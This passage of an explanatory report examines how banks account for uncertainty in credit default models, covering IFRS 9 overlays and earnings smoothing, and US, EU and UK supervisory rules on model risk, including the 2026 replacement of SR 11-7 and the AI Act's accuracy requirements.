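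They account for the range itself in capital rather than in the reserve. This agrees with IFRS 9, under which the provision reflects uncertainty only to the extent that it changes the expected loss.

### What a bank has to disclose

Investors can learn about the range from the notes to the accounts. The international accounting standard IAS 1 requires a company to disclose the major sources of estimation uncertainty that carry a significant risk of a material adjustment within the next financial year. This requirement moves to IAS 8 in January 2027. A company can meet it by showing how sensitive a figure is to its assumptions, or by giving a range of reasonably possible outcomes.

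Large UK banks such as Lloyds and Barclays publish their provision alongside what it would be if each economic scenario were certain to happen. For the mortgages above, they would show a provision of €579,000 alongside scenario figures of €82,000, €400,000 and €1,434,000.

A table like this shows how the provision changes with the economy, but very little about how it depends on the PD model, because the bank uses the same model in every row. In the US lender's baseline scenario, the choice of model alone changed the result by a third or more. A bank could add a row showing the provision with every PD raised by one standard error, counting only the shared part of the error.

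### Overlays

When a bank thinks its model doesn't account for something, it usually adds an amount, called an overlay or post-model adjustment, to the model's output. Overlays became common during the pandemic. In the ECB's survey of 53 banks, they still made up about a quarter of the provisions on performing loans at the end of 2023, with no visible downward trend. The survey covered six risks for which banks have little historical data: energy supply, supply chains, the environment, inflation, geopolitics and high interest rates. Depending on the risk, 53% to 76% of banks used overlays for it, and 2% to 30% didn't consider it at all or dismissed it without proper analysis.

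Bailey (2025) wrote *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* for banks' finance chiefs on behalf of the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority. Bailey told them that model risk remained elevated because current conditions probably differ from those the models were built for. Overlays for borrowers who might struggle with higher payments or refinancing had generally shrunk, in some cases because those difficulties had already shown up in the loans. Bailey wants banks to check that their overlays are complete and to improve their models so that they need fewer overlays.

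Bailey recommends that banks set an "operating boundary", the range of economic conditions in which a bank expects its model to be reliable. A model fitted to years of low inflation may fail when inflation is high. Outside the boundary, the model's error bar is no longer a good guide to its errors, so a bank has most reason to consider an overlay there. Some banks had no boundaries and no plans to set them.

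An overlay still has to be unbiased, so a wide error bar alone doesn't justify one. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to exporters with a PD of 2% and an LGD of 40%, and it sees a 20% chance of a trade dispute that would raise the PD to 6%. The dispute would add €1.6 million to expected losses, so the overlay should be 20% of that, or €320,000. Adding the full €1.6 million to be safe would again put a margin of conservatism into the bank's accounts.

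### Do overlays smooth earnings?

One objection to overlays is that managers can use them to smooth profits, adding to them in good years and releasing them in bad ones. The 20% in the last example is a judgement, and it would be hard to prove that it should have been 10% or 40%. *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays* reports that the EBA and the Bank of England raised concerns about overlays within a few weeks of each other in late 2023.

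The ECB found evidence for the objection when it compared 51 banks' profits before provisions with their provisions at the end of 2023, both as a share of performing loans. More profitable banks had significantly larger overlays, while the provisions from their models showed no relationship with profit.

This comparison covers different banks at one date, so it doesn't show any bank adding to its overlays in good years and releasing them in bad ones. More profitable banks might also lend to riskier customers at higher interest rates. That would explain the finding only if their models miss the extra risk, because the models didn't produce larger provisions for these banks. The finding is therefore still a reason for suspicion.

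The ECB replies that the alternatives are worse. If a bank ignores a new risk, its provisions will be systematically too low, and if it forces the risk into a model without enough data, it damages the model. The ECB therefore accepts overlays but wants banks to base them on a sound method rather than purely subjective estimates.

Banks can also test their overlays once the losses are known. Bailey asks them to monitor their provisions before and after these adjustments. If a model predicted losses of €8 million, an overlay raised this to €10 million and the losses came to €9.7 million, the overlay improved the forecast. One such year proves little, for the same reasons that one year can't validate a PD. But if a bank's overlays rise and fall with its profits for several years and don't bring its forecasts closer to actual losses, its auditors should ask why the bank makes them.

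## What must lenders tell supervisors about model uncertainty?

None of the main US, EU or UK rules on lending models requires an error bar on an individual borrower's PD. European capital rules require a margin for error and accounting standards require some disclosure about the total provision, but both apply to groups of loans. The other rules mostly concern how a lender builds, tests and limits its models. US regulators came closest to asking for a range in 2011, when they suggested one, but dropped the suggestion in April 2026.

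| Rules | Who they cover | What they ask for | Error bar on an individual's PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 to April 2026 | Banks | Understand and allow for model uncertainty | Encouraged, in general terms |
| US guidance since April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Understand a model's reliability and limitations | Unmentioned |
| ECB guide, machine-learning section | Banks' own capital models | Explainability, and performance that justifies complexity | Unmentioned |
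| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI that scores individuals | Declare the system's accuracy and its limits | Unmentioned |
| UK principles | Banks with approved capital models | Test models, adjust them and limit their use | Not required |

### The American suggestion of 2011

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. US banks worked from it for fifteen years. The regulators wrote that a bank can sometimes quantify a model's uncertainty, for example by "the confidence interval around a statistical model's point estimate". They added that a range of outputs can help avoid "spurious precision".

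Both remarks were suggestions, and neither referred specifically to PDs. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), doesn't mention confidence intervals. It does call for banks to show that they understand and account for their models' uncertainty, perhaps by adjusting a model's output, relying on it less or using other models alongside it.

The regulators had two kinds of range in mind, the confidence interval and the range that comes from changing the model's inputs and assumptions. A lender could have followed the suggestion with either, but the two can be very different. For the applicant who scored 603 points at the start, a large scorecard's confidence interval would be only about 0.2 percentage points wide, but adding one missing late payment to the file would double the PD.

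The Federal Reserve and OCC also recommended intervals for back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with later outcomes. They told banks to investigate significant cases where outcomes fell outside the expected range. For a default rate, this works only if the range allows for chance variation in next year's defaults, which a confidence interval for the PD doesn't.

They were wary of conservative adjustments too. They pointed out that an extreme value from a model's distribution isn't necessarily cautious, because the distribution itself may be wrong. For example, the upper bound from a scorecard fitted to a single year of loans would provide almost no protection against a moderate downturn. Excessive caution may also lead people to ignore a model that they know overstates risk.

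When a bank had too little data to validate a model, as with a new type of customer, the regulators wanted it to say so in its reports to the model's users and senior management, and to compensate with other controls. A lender could comply by reporting that it has no default history for thin-file applicants and capping the number of loans it makes to them. Management would learn more from that report than from a narrow confidence interval calculated for another product.

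### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, drops all the wording on confidence intervals, point estimates and ranges of outputs. It uses the word "uncertainty" only once, in a warning about using a model beyond its intended purpose.

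The remaining guidance is more general. Validation includes an assessment of a model's reliability and limitations, and people who use the output "benefit from understanding and communicating limitations". A lender could still describe those limitations with error bars, or it could just write that its model is less reliable for people with short credit histories, without working out whether a PD of 6% for such a person could really be 7% or 14%.

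The regulators also stopped recommending that banks review every model at least once a year. How often a bank validates a model now depends on factors such as its purpose, its method and how much it changes. The definition of a model is also narrower, covering only "complex" quantitative methods and excluding simple arithmetic. A scorecard's points table is simple arithmetic, but the regression behind it is covered because the regulators state that the principles apply to traditional statistical models. The principles also apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, such as boosted trees and ordinary neural networks.

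The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. A lender that used a language model to estimate a company's PD from its memo, as in the *ProbabilityBench* experiment, would have to rely on its own governance practices. Those PDs probably need more checking than a scorecard's, because giving the models more examples didn't always make their probabilities more accurate.

The biggest change may be in enforcement. The regulators state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but add in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices or violations of law. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance by never examining the error in its thin-file PDs. The examiner could still object to the lending as unsafe if the bank had relied on those PDs to lend heavily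 and couldn't absorb the possible losses.

The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The new text has no section on credit scoring.

### Questions about AI that are still open

The OCC said in the same bulletin that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". DefenseStorm (2026), which sells monitoring software to banks, reported that the request had not appeared by mid-June. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note from the consultancy CRA, still described the request as "planned" on 9 July.

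Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for assessing whether existing AI guidance is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Examiners are asking banks how they use AI but aren't yet prescribing anything, according to unnamed sources in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

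Smaller banks may hear more from their state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI. An examiner with such a list could ask a lender of any size how it knows which of its PDs are least reliable.

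### Explainability in the ECB's guide

Since July 2025, the ECB's guide to internal models has included a section on machine learning. The ECB expects machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The guide covers models that banks use to calculate capital, so it doesn't apply to a lender that uses machine learning only to approve loans.

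The results of Amed and colleagues illustrate the second expectation. Boosted trees ranked small-business borrowers far better than logistic regression did, which strongly supports using the more complex model. On peer-to-peer loans, boosted trees raised the AUC by only 0.003, and a bank would struggle to justify the extra complexity for such a small gain.

Neither expectation reveals how uncertain a PD is. An explanation might show that heavy credit card use raised an applicant's PD from 4% to 6%. The same explanation could apply to borrowers A and B, although only B's PD is uncertain. The margin of conservatism does allow for estimation error in these capital models, but it applies to a grade's PD and doesn't show the difference in uncertainty between A and B either.

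### Accuracy under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set their credit score, with an exception for fraud detection. This applies to all lenders, including those that aren't banks. Systems for scoring companies aren't in this category, and a recital to the Act says that systems used to calculate banks' capital requirements shouldn't be treated as high-risk. A bank that also used its capital model to approve consumer loans would presumably still have to comply with the high-risk rules for that use.

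It is less clear whether the Act covers an ordinary scorecard. The Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, and it's debatable whether a logistic regression does this once its coefficients are fixed. The title of Poretschkin and Naeven's paper refers to this question.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. Where appropriate, they must cover the system's performance for particular groups of people and include information that helps users interpret the output. A bank that builds its own scoring system is both its provider and its user.

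An AUC of 0.85 measures average accuracy across all applicants. The information on groups could be more useful. A loan officer who knew that a score was less accurate for minority applicants, as Blattner and Nelson found, would have some reason to ask for more documents. But the group information still wouldn't give the officer a range for an individual applicant's default probability. A provider could include such a range in the help with interpreting the output, but the Act doesn't mention one.

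An amendment has moved the start date for these obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems put on the market before the new date will be covered only if they are substantially modified afterwards, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

Lenders refit their scoring models regularly. If a refit counts as a substantial modification, a lender could avoid the new obligations by leaving an old model unchanged. That would be bad for borrowers, since the models in Amed and colleagues' simulations ranked them less accurately without retraining.

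### The UK's principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority's five principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to UK banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles cover the identification and classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do when a model has weaknesses. They apply to all of these banks' models, including those used only for lending decisions.

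Under the last principle, which is the most relevant to error bars, a bank should adjust a model's output, restrict its use or add other controls if the model performs poorly or misses a risk. The bank would need some estimate of the model's error to choose a sensible adjustment, but the principles don't require an interval. It could estimate the error by bootstrapping, comparing several models or relying on expert judgement.

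### Should supervisors ask for a range?

One argument for flexible guidance is that the cost of error bars is hard to justify for a lender with few applicants near the cut-off. A small bank that buys its scores from a vendor may not be able to calculate them. Randall (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* that Bowman has called on regulators to scale back oversight requirements for smaller institutions.

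A badly written requirement could also do harm. In earlier examples, a PD of 6% had a range of 5.9% to 6.1% when only sampling error in the scorecard counted, 3.3% to 10.5% when the comparison was with a similar model, and 1.5% to 21% when the credit file was noisy. If a rule asked only for "a 95% range", lenders would have a strong incentive to report the narrowest. A supervisor might then have more confidence in the PD than if the lender had reported no range.

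But flexibility leaves the decision to people who may prefer not to know how uncertain a model is. The Federal Reserve and OCC noted in 2011 that model users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and may think a model is sound because its results look favourable. A sales team paid by the number of loans has little reason to ask whether the PDs are too low. Supervisors could ask instead, but they do not criticise a bank solely for departing from the current US guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged US regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, though out of concern about AI-enabled risks more broadly.

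A supervisor would find a range for each segment more useful than one for each borrower. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans of €10,000, with an average PD of 6% and an LGD of 60%. The expected loss is €3.6 million. Of these loans, 2,000 went to people with thin files, each of whom has a PD of either 2% or 14%.

If those PDs are independent, the errors nearly cancel, and the total expected loss is known to within about €30,000. If the 2,000 borrowers share one unknown PD, the total is either €3.12 million or €4.56 million. A single range for the segment's average PD would show the supervisor which case applied, but 2,000 individual error bars would not, because they would be identical in both cases.

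Supervisors could therefore ask for a range only for large segments and new products, and let lenders decide whether they need one for each applicant. Lenders would have to state which errors the range includes and how earlier ranges compared with later default rates. Supervisors would also have to set the confidence level, which European capital rules leave open, so that lenders' ranges could be compared.
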